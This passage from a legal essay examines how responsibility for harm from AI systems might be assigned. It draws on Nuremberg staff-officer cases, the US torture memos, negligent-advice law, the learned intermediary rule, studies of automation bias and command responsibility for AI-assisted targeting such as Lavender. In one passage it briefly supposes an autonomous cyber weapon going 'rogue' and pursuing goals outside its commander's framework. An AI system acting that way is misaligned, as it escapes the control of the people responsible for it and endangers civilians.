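| Barbarossa Jurisdiction Order | Officers could have Soviet civilians shot without trial | Did most to settle the final text | Guilty |
| Commando Order | Troops were to kill captured commandos | Suggested strained arguments to make it look legal | Guilty, in a lesser role |
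| Night and Fog Decree | Germany would secretly remove resistance suspects from occupied countries | Shaped the final text and arranged for special courts to try them | Guilty |

While the Barbarossa order was being drafted, an army general wanted the military courts to keep jurisdiction over doubtful cases. Lehmann objected that troops would then hand over exactly the cases they found awkward, and the final order gave the courts no jurisdiction. The tribunal found that Lehmann wanted to spare the courts Hitler's complaints about leniency and was ready to sacrifice innocent people to do so. It sentenced him to seven years in prison.

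The judges' general rule, reproduced in the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The German High Command Trial* (1949), is that a staff officer who turns a criminal idea into a military order commits a crime, even though the order takes effect only in a commander's name. But a chief of staff who plays no part in criminal orders isn't liable for crimes committed within the command, because he can only report them to his general.

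Otto Wöhler's case shows that liability depended heavily on taking part in the crime. While he was chief of staff of the German 11th Army, mobile killing units murdered about 90,000 people in its area. The tribunal found that he knew about the murders, but it did not convict him for knowing. It relied on orders he had signed assigning the units to the places where they operated. He received a sentence of eight years in prison.

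To be guilty of the separate crime of waging aggressive war, a defendant had to know that the war was aggressive and be in a position to shape or influence the policy. This test could cover a powerful adviser without formal authority, but it excluded soldiers and officers who only carried out the policy.

A model that turns a ministry's instruction to "deal with the organisers" into a daily list of names to arrest does work like Lehmann's, because it supplies the details the instruction needs to take effect. If a developer designs a system for this task and knows what the ministry wants, its engineers and managers are in roughly Lehmann's position. If an official uses a general model to correct the grammar of an arrest order, the help is closer to Lehmann's immaterial edit. The comparison fails for most other outputs because Lehmann read the orders he worked on, while nobody at a developer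 reads most of what its model writes. A prosecutor would have to find evidence of guilty knowledge elsewhere, such as in the contract or the support tickets.

The tribunals also convicted three men who played different parts in the same policy, and didn't excuse any of them because another was guilty. Lehmann shaped the Night and Fog Decree, Schlegelberger signed the decree that passed its victims to the courts, and Wolfgang Mettgenberg, a ministry official, helped carry it out, according to the trial transcript held by Harvard Law School (1947).

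### The torture memos

In 2002 the CIA asked the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel how far interrogators could go without breaking the law against torture. In a memo signed by Jay Bybee and reportedly drafted by John Yoo, the office concluded that physical pain counted as torture only at a level associated with death, organ failure or permanent loss of a bodily function. The lawyers, who did not interrogate anyone themselves, also wrote a second memo about particular techniques the CIA wanted to use.

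The department's ethics office investigated for almost five years. JURIST's *DOJ clears Bush administration lawyers of professional misconduct allegations* (2010) reports that the office found that Yoo had committed intentional professional misconduct by failing to give independent and candid advice, and that Bybee had acted in "reckless disregard" of the same duty. The office also suggested that the answer was largely settled in advance. An article carried by Global Policy Forum quotes the office as saying that the CIA's lawyer had admitted seeking "maximum legal protection" for the agency's officers, although he objected to that account of his remarks.

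David Margolis, a senior career official, overruled the ethics office in January 2010. Under the office's own framework, misconduct required the breach of a known and unambiguous standard. In *Memorandum of Decision Regarding the Objections to the Findings of Professional Misconduct*, Margolis (2010) was not persuaded that the office had identified one, and he noted that it hadn't applied the framework in its first two drafts. He said the lawyers had shown poor judgment but refused to refer them to the state bars, where they could have lost their licences. He also said he was not endorsing the memos. According to Mother Jones' *OPR* (2010), he considered it a "close question" whether Yoo had acted intentionally or recklessly.

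José Padilla, an American whom the military held as an enemy combatant for more than three and a half years, sued Yoo for one dollar. He alleged that interrogators had abused him and that Yoo had done more than advise. Padilla claimed that Yoo had belonged to a small group of officials who made detention policy, and had then written memos to justify choices he had helped to make. The trial judge let the case go ahead, holding that Padilla had adequately alleged Yoo's personal responsibility.

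The appeals court reversed in 2012. Officials are immune from such suits unless every reasonable official would have known that the conduct was unlawful. In *Jose Padilla, et al v. John Yoo*, Judge Fisher (2012) assumed that the treatment amounted to torture, but held that this had not been clearly established in 2001–03. It had also been debatable whether an enemy combatant had the same constitutional rights as an ordinary prisoner. Yoo was therefore immune. A commentary on Lawfare called it a "logical leap" to make so much depend on whether the treatment was torture or merely cruel, inhuman or degrading. That criticism seems fair, since lesser cruelty can also violate the Constitution.

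Lehmann and Schlegelberger wrote rules for others to carry out, knew what the rules were for, and could not plausibly have thought them lawful. Yoo wrote opinions about what existing law allowed, and his reviewers could not agree that he had broken a clear standard. These differences are the best legal explanation of why the Nuremberg advice was punishable and Yoo's was not. The forum also mattered, because judges from an occupying power tried the Germans, whereas Yoo's former department reviewed his work and American courts applied an immunity designed to protect officials. A legal opinion can still be criminal if its author knows that the plan it concerns is a crime and writes the opinion to further it, because that is a form of aiding and abetting.

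Margolis's reasoning would protect many AI developers from a charge of misconduct. If a company tells a client that its model is safe when the field has no settled test of safety, it is hard to prove that the company knowingly broke a standard. This protection weakens as testing standards develop, and it is strongest where knowledge is least settled, which is also where the client most needs candid advice.

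### When a client may rely on advice

An adviser can be liable in negligence without knowing that the advice is wrong. The leading English case is *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). An advertising agency that was about to spend its own money on behalf of a client asked, through its bank, whether the client was creditworthy. The client's bank, Heller, gave a favourable reference without charge. The client went into liquidation and the agency lost about £17,000.

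In Hedley Byrne v Heller, the House of Lords held that someone who gives information or advice can owe a duty of care even without a contract. The adviser must have taken on responsibility for the statement, and the other party must reasonably rely on it in a way the adviser knew about or should have expected. But Heller, a bank, had written that its credit reference was "without responsibility", so the advertising agency that relied on it lost.

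A notice saying "this model can make mistakes" is more likely to protect a developer from liability to a hospital with its own experts than to a consumer. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), the House of Lords held a surveyor liable to a home buyer who had relied on a report written for her mortgage lender. The surveyor had disclaimed liability, but the judges found the disclaimer unreasonable under a 1977 statute.

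Ordinary negligence law covers the triage patient's physical injury, so she would not need *Hedley Byrne*, which matters mainly for financial loss. The hospital is the more natural claimant under *Hedley Byrne*, since the patient never saw anything the developer wrote. After compensating her, the hospital could try to recover the money by arguing that it had relied on the developer's description of the model.

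### Which losses the adviser must cover

An adviser who gives careless advice may not be liable for every loss that follows, even if the client reasonably relied on it. In *SAAMCO* (1996), lenders had made loans relying on careless property valuations and then lost money when the market collapsed. Lord Hoffmann gave the example of a doctor who carelessly tells a mountaineer that his knee is fit. The mountaineer goes on a climb he would otherwise have cancelled and suffers an injury unrelated to his knee. The doctor isn't liable, although the injury would not have happened without the advice.

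According to Lord Hoffmann, an adviser who advises a client on what to do must take care to consider all the relevant consequences, and is liable for every foreseeable loss that results from taking that course. An adviser who only supplies information for the client's own decision is liable for the consequences of the information being wrong. Courts identified those consequences with a counterfactual test, which asks whether the client would have suffered the same loss if the information had been true.

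Suppose a valuer tells a bank that a building worth £7 million is worth £10 million. The bank lends £8 million, which it would not have done if it had known the truth. The borrower defaults, the market falls, and the bank sells the building for £4 million. Leaving aside interest and costs, the bank loses £4 million.

If the valuation had been right, the bank would have had another £3 million of security and lost only £1 million. The valuer therefore pays £3 million, and the bank bears the rest. If the building had instead sold for £6 million, the bank would have lost £2 million. The missing security would have covered that whole loss, so the valuer would pay all of it. An adviser whose job was to tell the bank whether to make the loan could owe the full £4 million in the original example.

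The £3 million cap only approximates the loss due to the error. If the building had really been worth £10 million and had fallen by the same proportion in the crash, it would have sold for about £5.7 million. The bank would still have lost £2.3 million, so only £1.7 million of its loss would be due to the error. Courts use the gap between the valuation and the true value on the valuation date, which is simpler and more generous to the lender.

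The distinction between advice and information caused trouble because most professionals provide both. In 2006 the accountants Grant Thornton wrongly told Manchester Building Society, a mortgage lender, that it could use hedge accounting. This would have kept changes in the value of its interest rate swaps (contracts that exchange fixed for variable interest payments) from disturbing its accounts. The society bought long-term swaps on that basis. When the error came to light, it had to report large losses, no longer had enough capital to satisfy its regulator, and paid to get out of the swaps.

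The lower courts refused to make Grant Thornton pay that cost. Linklaters' *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton UK LLP* explains that the Supreme Court reversed them in 2021 and held that the scope of an adviser's duty depends on the purpose of the advice, judged objectively. The society had wanted to know whether it could use this accounting method and still have enough capital to run its business, and it suffered the loss that correct advice would have protected it from. But the court halved the damages for the society's own negligence, according to Conventus Law (2021).

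The majority kept both of Lord Hoffmann's ideas but reduced their role. According to A&O Shearman's *New legal test for professional negligence*, the categories of advice and information are no longer rigid, and the counterfactual is a cross-check on a conclusion that judges reach by looking at the purpose of the duty. The barristers Maynard-Connor and Wildridge (2021), in *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton UK LLP [2021] UKSC 20*, called this a controversial simplification. The new approach is easier to state, but it leaves more room for argument about the purpose of a piece of advice.

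The same seven judges applied the approach to medicine in *Khan v Meadows*, a companion case that Clyde & Co's *SAAMCo, Supreme Court and Scope of Duty* (2021) also discusses. A woman wanted to know whether she carried the gene for haemophilia, and a doctor carelessly led her to believe she did not. Her son was born with haemophilia and, unrelatedly, autism. She would have ended the pregnancy if she had known he had haemophilia. The court held the doctor liable for the costs of the haemophilia, which the parties put at £1.4 million, but not for the costs of the autism, which would have brought the total to £9 million.

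### The triage developer as an adviser

In the version of the triage case where the developer hid its test result, the developer might also have told the hospital that the model misses one in 500 sepsis cases in every group of patients. Among 500 sepsis patients on the drug, the model actually misses ten, but it would miss only one if the statement were true. Nine of the ten misses therefore result from the statement being false, and a court would probably find that the injured patient was among the nine.

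A court applying the 2021 approach would also ask why the developer gave the figure. If hospitals use it to decide how many cases a nurse should check, a case missed after a hospital cuts back review is the risk the figure was supposed to help them manage. The developer's position is better if it stated that the figure applied only where a nurse reviews every patient, because it then took no responsibility for how the model would perform without that review.

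Some losses would still fall outside the developer's duty. Suppose the hospital would never have bought the model if it had known the truth, and criminals later break into the software and steal patient records. The theft would not have happened without the false figure, but, like the mountaineer's injury, it would fall outside the duty because the figure had nothing to do with data security.

In the original version, where the developer disclosed the weakness deep in the documentation, the counterfactual does not help the hospital because the information was true. The hospital would have to argue that the developer disclosed it badly. The answer changes again if the developer's consultants recommended cutting nurse review to one case in ten, because they would have guided the decision that exposed the patient to harm. The developer could hardly argue that staffing was the hospital's responsibility.

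### When a warning to the expert is enough

Under American courts' learned intermediary rule, a prescription drug's maker satisfies its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor rather than the patient. Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* (2025) traces the rule to assumptions about doctors, including that they know enough to weigh a drug's risks and that they have a direct relationship with the patient. A court quoted in Reed Smith's *The Learned Intermediary Rule* reasoned that general information from a manufacturer can't replace a doctor's judgment about one patient's symptoms.

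The developer of a triage tool would like to be treated as the drug maker, with the hospital as the doctor. The rule protects the developer only if its warning was adequate, and mentioning a serious defect deep in a manual may not be enough. The comparison also fits poorly because a prescribing doctor both reads the warning and sees the patient, while in the hospital a purchasing or IT team reads the documentation and a nurse sees the patient. Unless somebody passes the warning on, no one both knows about the defect and sees the patient. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* finds little case law on injuries from AI tools in health care, so it is uncertain how courts will treat such cases.

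The rule also has an exception that fits cases where the reviewer is hurried. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a man contracted polio after taking an oral vaccine at a mass immunisation clinic. A federal appeals court held that the manufacturer had to make sure warnings reached the people taking the vaccine, because no doctor was weighing the risks for each of them. A person who approves AI outputs every few seconds isn't weighing the risks either. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used an algorithm to reject more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report, but if the figure is right, those doctors could not have read the files.

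Responsibility for a review that short depends on who set the pace. If the developer sold its system by promising that one nurse could clear 500 cases an hour, it can't treat her as the expert who makes the system safe. If it designed the system for careful review and the hospital cut the time without telling it, most of the fault is probably the hospital's, at least until the developer learns about the change.

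A reviewer with plenty of time may still be unable to check the output. Suppose a model detects sepsis from patterns in heart-rate data hours before any symptoms appear. The patient looks well to the nurse whether the model is right or wrong, so she can't follow an instruction to "verify the result before relying on it". A useful warning would tell her when to distrust the model and what to do instead, for example to order a blood test for every patient on a drug that makes the model unreliable, however the model ranks them.

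A 2016 US statute exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device, but only if the software lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations. Courts deciding liability don't have to use the same test, but it would be a sensible way to limit the learned intermediary rule.

### How well people check AI advice

Experiments give developers little reason to assume that a human reviewer will catch their models' errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. The study did not test the radiologists without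 suggestions, so part of each gap may come from correct suggestions helping them rather than wrong ones misleading them.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023), clinicians working on their own diagnosed a baseline of 73 percent of written cases correctly. Their accuracy fell to 62 percent when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, and showing them an explanation of the model's reasoning did not significantly reduce the drop.

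Training may not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Those who received error-free advice scored about 85 percent, while those whose advice contained errors in half the cases scored about 73 percent. The trial was small and used written cases. Its errors were also far more frequent than those in a good clinical product, though rarer errors may be even harder to catch.

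People don't always defer to machines. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal et al., 2023) found that radiologists often gave AI predictions too little weight relative to their own judgment. A court should therefore want evidence about the particular task, and shouldn't presume that every reviewer simply accepts the AI's output. The developer is usually well placed to produce some of this evidence by testing the model together with the people who will use it.

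Over-reliance also makes nurse review less protective in the triage case. Suppose a nurse would catch eight of the model's ten misses without seeing its ranking, but a reassuring ranking makes her overlook four of those eight. Full review then saves four patients instead of eight, so the hospital removed less protection than it appeared to by cutting review to one case in ten. This supports the hospital's argument that the cut did not cause this patient's injury, but weakens the defense of a developer that relied on nurse review to make a known defect acceptable.

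The developer can use the same evidence to argue that a better warning would have changed nothing, because the nurses would have trusted the ranking anyway. California's Supreme Court made this argument harder in drug cases in 2024, in a ruling that Winston & Strawn's *Product Liability & Mass Torts Digest* describes as a new path for proving causation. Patients can now show that the doctor would have passed on a stronger warning and that a prudent patient would then have refused the treatment, instead of having to show that the warning would have stopped the doctor from prescribing it. This wouldn't help someone who arrives in an emergency department with sepsis, since nobody asks her whether she wants a model to rank her. Her lawyers would have to show that a prominent warning would have led the hospital to change its procedure, for instance by sending every patient on the drug to a nurse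 before the model ranked them.

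## Command responsibility and control over an AI system

An officer who gives analysts a few seconds to approve each target may never look at a target personally, just as a hospital manager who cuts nurse review never misses a case of sepsis. Criminal law has a special rule for superiors, mostly military ones, who let the people under them commit crimes. Under command responsibility, a superior can be guilty without having ordered the crimes or helped with them. Besides the crimes themselves, prosecutors have to prove three things:

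- The superior had effective control over the people who committed the crimes.
- The superior knew about the crimes or, under most versions of the rule, should have known.
- The superior failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

Some lawyers want to extend this rule to AI systems that help to choose targets, with the system taking the soldier's place.

### From Yamashita to Bemba

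General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded Japan's forces in the Philippines from October 1944 until the surrender. An American military commission tried him for failing to control troops who had massacred civilians and prisoners. The Supreme Court's 1946 opinion, excerpted in ICRC's *United States, In re Yamashita*, describes a list of 123 sets of acts. One entry alleged that soldiers had brutally mistreated and killed more than 25,000 unarmed civilians in Batangas Province. Prosecutors did not charge Yamashita with ordering any of these acts. According to a law report held by Legal Tools, they argued that he "knew or must have known" of the crimes and permitted them.

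The commission sentenced Yamashita to death, and the Supreme Court let the conviction stand. The Court held that a commander has a duty to take whatever measures are within his power to protect civilians and prisoners, but it did not weigh the evidence against Yamashita. Justice Frank Murphy wrote in dissent that American forces had done everything they could to destroy Yamashita's communications and his control over his troops, and were now condemning him for losing it. The commission said it had taken those difficulties into account.

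Later courts dealt with part of Murphy's objection by requiring proof of effective control. Čelebići was a prison camp in Bosnia where guards killed and tortured Serb detainees in 1992. Prosecutors at the ICTY argued that Zejnil Delalić, who had coordinated the Bosnian forces in the area, was responsible because he had substantial influence over the camp. IRMCT's *Effective control v. substantial influence* reproduces the 2001 passage in which the appeals judges held that influence is not enough and that a superior needs the "material ability" to prevent subordinates' crimes or punish the offenders. ICTY's *Appeal Judgement in the Celebici case* (2001) records that the court upheld Delalić's acquittal.

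Command responsibility requires effective control, which even a very powerful person can lack. According to an extract published by the Case Matrix Network, the ICTY's trial judges found that Dario Kordić, a Bosnian Croat politician, had "tremendous influence and power" and sometimes issued orders to soldiers, but lacked effective control over them. The judges still convicted him of his own part in the crimes, and he went to prison.

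Article 28 of the Rome Statute sets different tests of knowledge for military and civilian superiors, and the ICTY used a third. Suppose drone operators have been deliberately firing on ambulances. One superior has a report about it in a pile of unread mail, and another has no report because nobody asked for one.

| Test of knowledge | Whom it covers | Report unread | No report requested |
|---|---|---|---|
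| "Had reason to know" | Superiors tried by the ICTY | Probably met | Not met |
| "Should have known" | Military commanders at the ICC | Met | Met if a reasonable commander would have asked |
| Knew, or "consciously disregarded" information that clearly indicated the crimes | Civilian superiors at the ICC | Met only if the superior had a good idea of what the report said and chose to ignore it | Not met |

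An AI company's executives are civilians, so at the ICC they would normally face the most lenient test for command responsibility. An executive who never asks what customers are doing is therefore at much less legal risk than a military officer who never asks about the troops' conduct.

The ICC's main case on what a superior must do is that of Jean-Pierre Bemba, who led a Congolese rebel movement. In October 2002 he sent troops to the Central African Republic to defend its president, and they murdered, raped and robbed civilians. Bemba set up inquiries and wrote to the United Nations. The Case Matrix Network quotes an early ruling, evidently from his case, in which judges dismissed a letter requesting an international investigation as neither necessary nor reasonable, especially since he sent it two months into the intervention. The trial judges convicted him in March 2016, and he received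 18 years in prison.

The International Criminal Court's appeals chamber acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba in June 2018 by three votes to two. The majority thought the trial judges had underestimated how hard it was for him to investigate troops in another country. A commander doesn't have to take every conceivable measure, and limited results don't prove that an inquiry was inadequate. According to *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020), it matters under the appeal ruling whether an inquiry had serious shortcomings that the commander knew about and could correct.

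There is also disagreement about what a guilty superior is guilty of. Article 28 makes commanders responsible "for" their subordinates' crimes, but ICTY judges held in *Halilović* (2005) that a commander is responsible for his own failure to act, in proportion to the gravity of the crimes. Buchan and Tsagourias prefer the ICTY's view, which seems fairer to an officer who was careless about a massacre but didn't want it.

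### Officers whose subordinates use AI

If operators know that their targeting software is marking ambulances as military trucks and they fire anyway, they have probably committed a war crime. Their colonel is liable if she should have known and did nothing. The ordinary rule of command responsibility applies because the operators are her subordinates and the software is their tool.

If the operators haven't noticed the error, they have attacked civilians by mistake and may have committed no crime, in which case the colonel had no crime to prevent. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, accepts this result for a first malfunction but not for later ones. Once the colonel and her operators know of the error, she has to stop them from using the system in ways that would now be criminal, even if that means withdrawing it until it is fixed.

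Later strikes might still not be crimes under the Rome Statute, which normally requires intent and knowledge. The ICC's appeals judges have interpreted this as virtual certainty about what will happen, and an operator who thinks the software is probably right this time lacks that certainty. *Retaining human responsibility in development and use of AWS*, a study of autonomous weapon systems by the Swedish research institute SIPRI, notes that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions punishes "wilful" attacks on civilians, and that international tribunals have read "wilful" to include recklessness. The same operator could therefore be guilty under the Protocol but not under the Rome Statute.

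In *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, Zamani fears that the "should have known" standard stops making sense when commanders neither control nor fully understand the systems they deploy. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a commander can't plead technical ignorance. She has to learn what the weapon can and can't do, question the information it gives her and install updates that make it better at recognising civilians. They don't expect her to foresee every way a learning system might react to a new environment, but they add that a reasonable commander wouldn't deploy a weapon she can't control, can't reliably predict or hasn't tested.

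That last point largely answers Zamani. A colonel who can't predict what an opaque system will do can still recognize that she can't, and that is a reason not to use it where there are many civilians.

The measures Spadaro suggests for the commander are fairly ordinary: training operators to recognise malfunctions and switch the system off, limiting where and for how long they use it, and demanding reports after attacks. Since Bemba's acquittal, a court would also have to consider which measures were practical for her. An officer who can pause a system remotely has less excuse than one whose enemy has jammed the link to it, which parallels Murphy's point about Yamashita.

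Article 28 also requires the crimes to be a result of the superior's failure to exercise proper control, and the judges in Bemba's case never agreed on how close that connection must be. The connection might be easier to prove when software is involved, because an expert could run the corrected software on the recorded data and see whether it still marks the ambulance as a truck, whereas nobody can rerun a battle with better-trained soldiers. This works only if the army kept the data and the old version. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, warn that investigators may struggle to reconstruct what happened if a system has changed since the attack.

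### Whether an AI system can be a subordinate

Responsibility is hard to assign when an AI system picks a civilian target and no human has the guilty mind that a war crime requires. Robert Sparrow argued that nobody can fairly be held responsible for such a killing. But if the system counts as a subordinate, its commander might be responsible for failing to restrain it.

Buchan and Tsagourias make the most careful argument for treating an AI system as a subordinate. They write about autonomous cyber weapons, programs that find and attack targets in computer networks. A soldier makes independent decisions but remains a subordinate because he makes them within a system of orders, supervision and correction. They think a cyber weapon can be in the same position. Its commander can limit its targets, watch what it does, change its instructions and withdraw it. She exercises this control through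 technical means, whereas an officer commanding soldiers would use personal or institutional ones.

Buchan and Tsagourias don't claim that commanders always have effective control. Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges used to enrich uranium, worked inside a network with no internet connection, so its operators couldn't contact it after releasing it. A weapon may also act in nanoseconds, or send back more data than anyone can read. They would leave control in such cases to be proved on the facts. They accept that command responsibility can't apply if a weapon goes "rogue" and pursues a goal outside its commander's framework, so their proposal doesn't cover the situation that worries people most.

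Command responsibility also requires that a subordinate commit a crime. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that a weapon might have knowledge in the legal sense, because it can detect a circumstance and register what will follow from an attack. They rely more on the argument that only the outward act matters. If a mentally ill soldier kills civilians, he may be excused, but his commander is still at fault for not stopping him. Buchan and Tsagourias would treat a machine the same way.

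Spadaro rejects the comparison between the weapon and a subordinate because everything that makes them look alike is also true of ordinary weapons. Officers also decide where to use artillery, when to withdraw it and what it may hit. She thinks control over a tool is different in kind from command over a person. Soldiers have common sense and a basic morality that training can build on, and the threat of punishment can deter them. Officers can delegate authority to soldiers because soldiers can bear responsibility for using it. Spadaro also points out that excuses such as mental illness are exceptional among soldiers, whereas a machine never has a guilty mind.

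Her conclusion is more convincing, partly because the rival view could make a commander liable for a machine's mistake when she wouldn't be liable for the same mistake by a soldier. Suppose a soldier reasonably mistakes a farmer carrying a shovel for a fighter with a rifle and shoots him. The soldier has committed no crime, so his commander isn't liable. If a machine makes the same mistake, only the outward act matters under the rival view, so the machine is treated as having committed a crime. Its commander is guilty if she should have expected errors of that kind, and any commander should expect some, because no system is perfect. She would then be at more risk of prison for using a machine than for using soldiers, even if the machine made fewer mistakes.

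Buchan and Tsagourias could reply that a commander is guilty only if she also failed to take reasonable measures. That would protect a careful commander, but applied to a careless one it amounts to a new crime of negligently supervising a weapon. Legislatures may have good reasons to create such a crime, but it would be more honest to do so openly than to treat the weapon as a soldier.

### What punishing a machine would mean

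A commander who learns of a crime too late to prevent it must still punish the offender or report the matter to the authorities, but a machine cannot be put on trial. Buchan and Tsagourias think a commander can satisfy the duty by restraining the weapon, either by correcting its code or by taking it out of service. They rely on the word "repress" in article 28, which the trial judges in Bemba's case defined with verbs such as "subdue", "restrain" and "keep or hold back".

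Spadaro doubts that reprogramming or deactivating a weapon serves any of the usual aims of punishment, which are retribution, incapacitation, deterrence and rehabilitation. This slightly overstates the case, since deactivating a weapon does incapacitate it. But recalling a car with bad brakes also incapacitates the car, and nobody considers that punishment. Reprogramming or deactivating a weapon can prevent further injuries, but it doesn't hold anyone accountable for the injuries the weapon has already caused.

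She also argues that a superior who can never punish a machine can't have effective control over it. This is her weaker argument, because the *Čelebići* judges defined control as the ability to prevent *or* punish, and an officer with an off switch can often prevent harm.

Scharf and Bazzy call AI systems "digital subordinates" and sort a commander's duties into training, intervening and disciplining. For an AI system, training means designing, testing and updating it to comply with the law of war, and intervening means monitoring it and being able to override it. They would discipline the humans who contributed to the harm rather than the machine, because the machine has no agency or intent. That is sensible, but it abandons most of the analogy to a human subordinate. If the humans deserve the discipline, prosecutors can ask directly what those humans did and who was in charge of them.

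### Whether a developer can be a commander

Scharf and Bazzy would count many more people as commanders. In their view, authority over an AI system is spread across a network, so developers, procurement officers and operators can each be a "de facto commander" of a different layer. A programmer whose training data cause the system to mistake civilians for fighters may influence more strikes than any officer in the field.

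Buchan and Tsagourias accept that a weapon can be a subordinate, but they do not count manufacturers, developers or the officials who authorise it for military use as its commanders. They would treat a programmer outside the military hierarchy as a commander only in very exceptional circumstances, for example if he controls how the weapon behaves while an officer decides when to use it and relies on his work without question.

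Excluding developers and procurement officers from command responsibility fits the case law better. A developer that sets the threshold for marking someone as a target greatly influences what happens later, but *Čelebići* held that influence isn't enough. A procurement officer can refuse to buy a system, but may have no power to stop a strike once the army has it.

The case is less clear for a developer that keeps some power over its system after delivery. Suppose a company hosts a model that a foreign army uses to choose targets. The company can update the model, refuse requests or close the account, so it seems to have the material ability to prevent some crimes. The trial judges in Bemba's case listed ten signs of effective control, and the company shows one of them, independent control over equipment for waging war. But it can't give orders to soldiers, or move, promote, discipline or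 investigate them. If it cuts off access, the army can carry on with another tool.

Vendors that have restricted or cut off military customers were using their power over a product, which doesn't make them those customers' superiors. In a judgment quoted by the Case Matrix Network, the judges said that effective control can extend to any civilian "vested with authority within a hierarchy", but a supplier has no place in its customer's hierarchy. An electricity company that supplies a barracks could also prevent some crimes by turning off the power, but it isn't the soldiers' commander. A vendor's power over its product still matters a great deal for blame.

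Even if courts accepted the model as a subordinate, the developer might have effective control only over a model that it hosts and monitors. It would have hardly any control over a model that it can't monitor, such as Claude Gov, and none over a downloaded copy.

Command responsibility could more realistically apply to a developer's managers through the actions of their own staff. For example, a company's engineers might work alongside an army during a war and adjust its target list, knowing that the list includes civilians. The engineers may be guilty of aiding and abetting, and their manager is a civilian superior who can reassign or dismiss them. If she consciously disregards clear information about what they are doing, article 28 could apply to her. Spadaro accepts this argument as long as prosecutors can attribute a war crime to the engineers themselves. SIPRI adds that command responsibility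 would be hard to apply to work that engineers finished before the armed conflict began.

Scharf and Bazzy's second proposal is to treat the AI system as a "digital co-perpetrator" and the people behind it as accessories. They rely on the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader whom the ICC convicted in 2014. Katanga had supplied weapons and helped coordinate an attack on the village of Bogoro, knowing that the attackers meant to commit crimes. Scharf and Bazzy argue that people who knowingly contribute to a dangerous targeting system should similarly answer for the unlawful attacks it makes possible.

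The analogy is weak because Katanga helped a group of humans who had a criminal purpose, and software has no such purpose. Zamani also reads the case in nearly the opposite way, as a refusal by the ICC to extend liability to people who merely foresee and accept a risk. If the army itself intends crimes, the law on accessories already covers a developer that knowingly contributes. The proposal would mainly extend liability to people who "should have known" what their work enabled, but the article under which the ICC convicted Katanga doesn't cover negligence.

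### Lavender and Gospel

Israel's use of AI in Gaza is the best-known test of these ideas, although the most important facts are in dispute. Scharf and Bazzy collect journalists' reports about it. Gospel, also called Habsora, recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender scores individual Palestinians from 1 to 100 on their similarity to known militants, using data such as WhatsApp group membership and frequent changes of phone. People who scored above a threshold, which reportedly changed over time, became potential targets.

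The Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 men. They reported that the army adopted the system widely after a check found it about 90 percent accurate, and that analysts often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a statement that the Guardian published in April 2024. It denied using any AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described the system in the reports as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers could attack. The IDF said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and IDF directives. It has openly described Gospel as a tool for producing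 targets quickly, with a human checking its recommendations.

If the IDF is right, its officers' main duty was to make sure that analysts really did carry out those checks under the pressure of war. If the journalists are right, the numbers are alarming. At 20 seconds each, one analyst could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. An error rate of 10 percent across the whole list would mean 3,700 men wrongly marked. (The reports don't establish that analysts reviewed every name, or that the army attacked everyone on the list.)

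On the journalists' account, a prosecutor can identify a superior without treating the AI system as a subordinate. The analysts and pilots are human subordinates, and the officer who decided that 20 seconds was enough knew about the rule because he or she made it. Scharf and Bazzy are right that blaming only the analysts, whom they call "rubber stamps", would let the people who authorised the procedure escape blame. But a prosecutor can pursue those people for what they ordered, without asking whether they failed to control a machine.

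A crime is much harder to establish. An analyst who believed Lavender's output was attacking someone he took for a fighter, so he may have lacked the necessary intent. Attackers have a legal duty to take feasible precautions, including checking their targets, but Spadaro notes that breaching it isn't in itself an international crime. An officer who approves a thousand strikes from a list with a 10 percent error rate is virtually certain to hit some of the wrong people, and a prosecutor might use this to argue intent. But armies that choose targets without AI can also be virtually certain of some mistakes over a long campaign, and the law doesn't treat every such campaign as an attack on civilians. The case would be stronger if the officer knew that a longer check would have removed most of the errors and had time to order one.

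According to Scharf and Bazzy, neither system estimates how many civilians a strike will kill. If so, humans had to decide how much civilian harm to accept. Humans also made that decision when Israel used an experimental AI audio tool in late 2023 to locate Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander. The New York Times reported that the resulting strike killed more than 125 civilians, and the Times of Israel reported that officers had approved it despite internal warnings that it would destroy several apartment buildings. The IDF said at the time that it had hit a Hamas command centre and tunnels beneath the buildings. Whether the strike was lawful depends on how officers weighed the expected deaths against the military advantage, and that decision remained theirs even though the tool helped find Biari.

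Lavender also differs from a commercial product because its reported developer, the intelligence unit 8200, belongs to the army, so its engineers have military superiors. If the engineers deliberately set the threshold low enough to include people they knew to be civilians, those superiors could be liable under the ordinary doctrine of command responsibility. They would face the stricter "should have known" test, which would not apply to a private supplier's executives.

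### Duties to find out, supervise and stop

Command responsibility will rarely apply to AI developers, and it does not apply to a hospital. It is more useful as a way of thinking about blame, because it identifies what people in charge owe to those whom their subordinates or tools might hurt.

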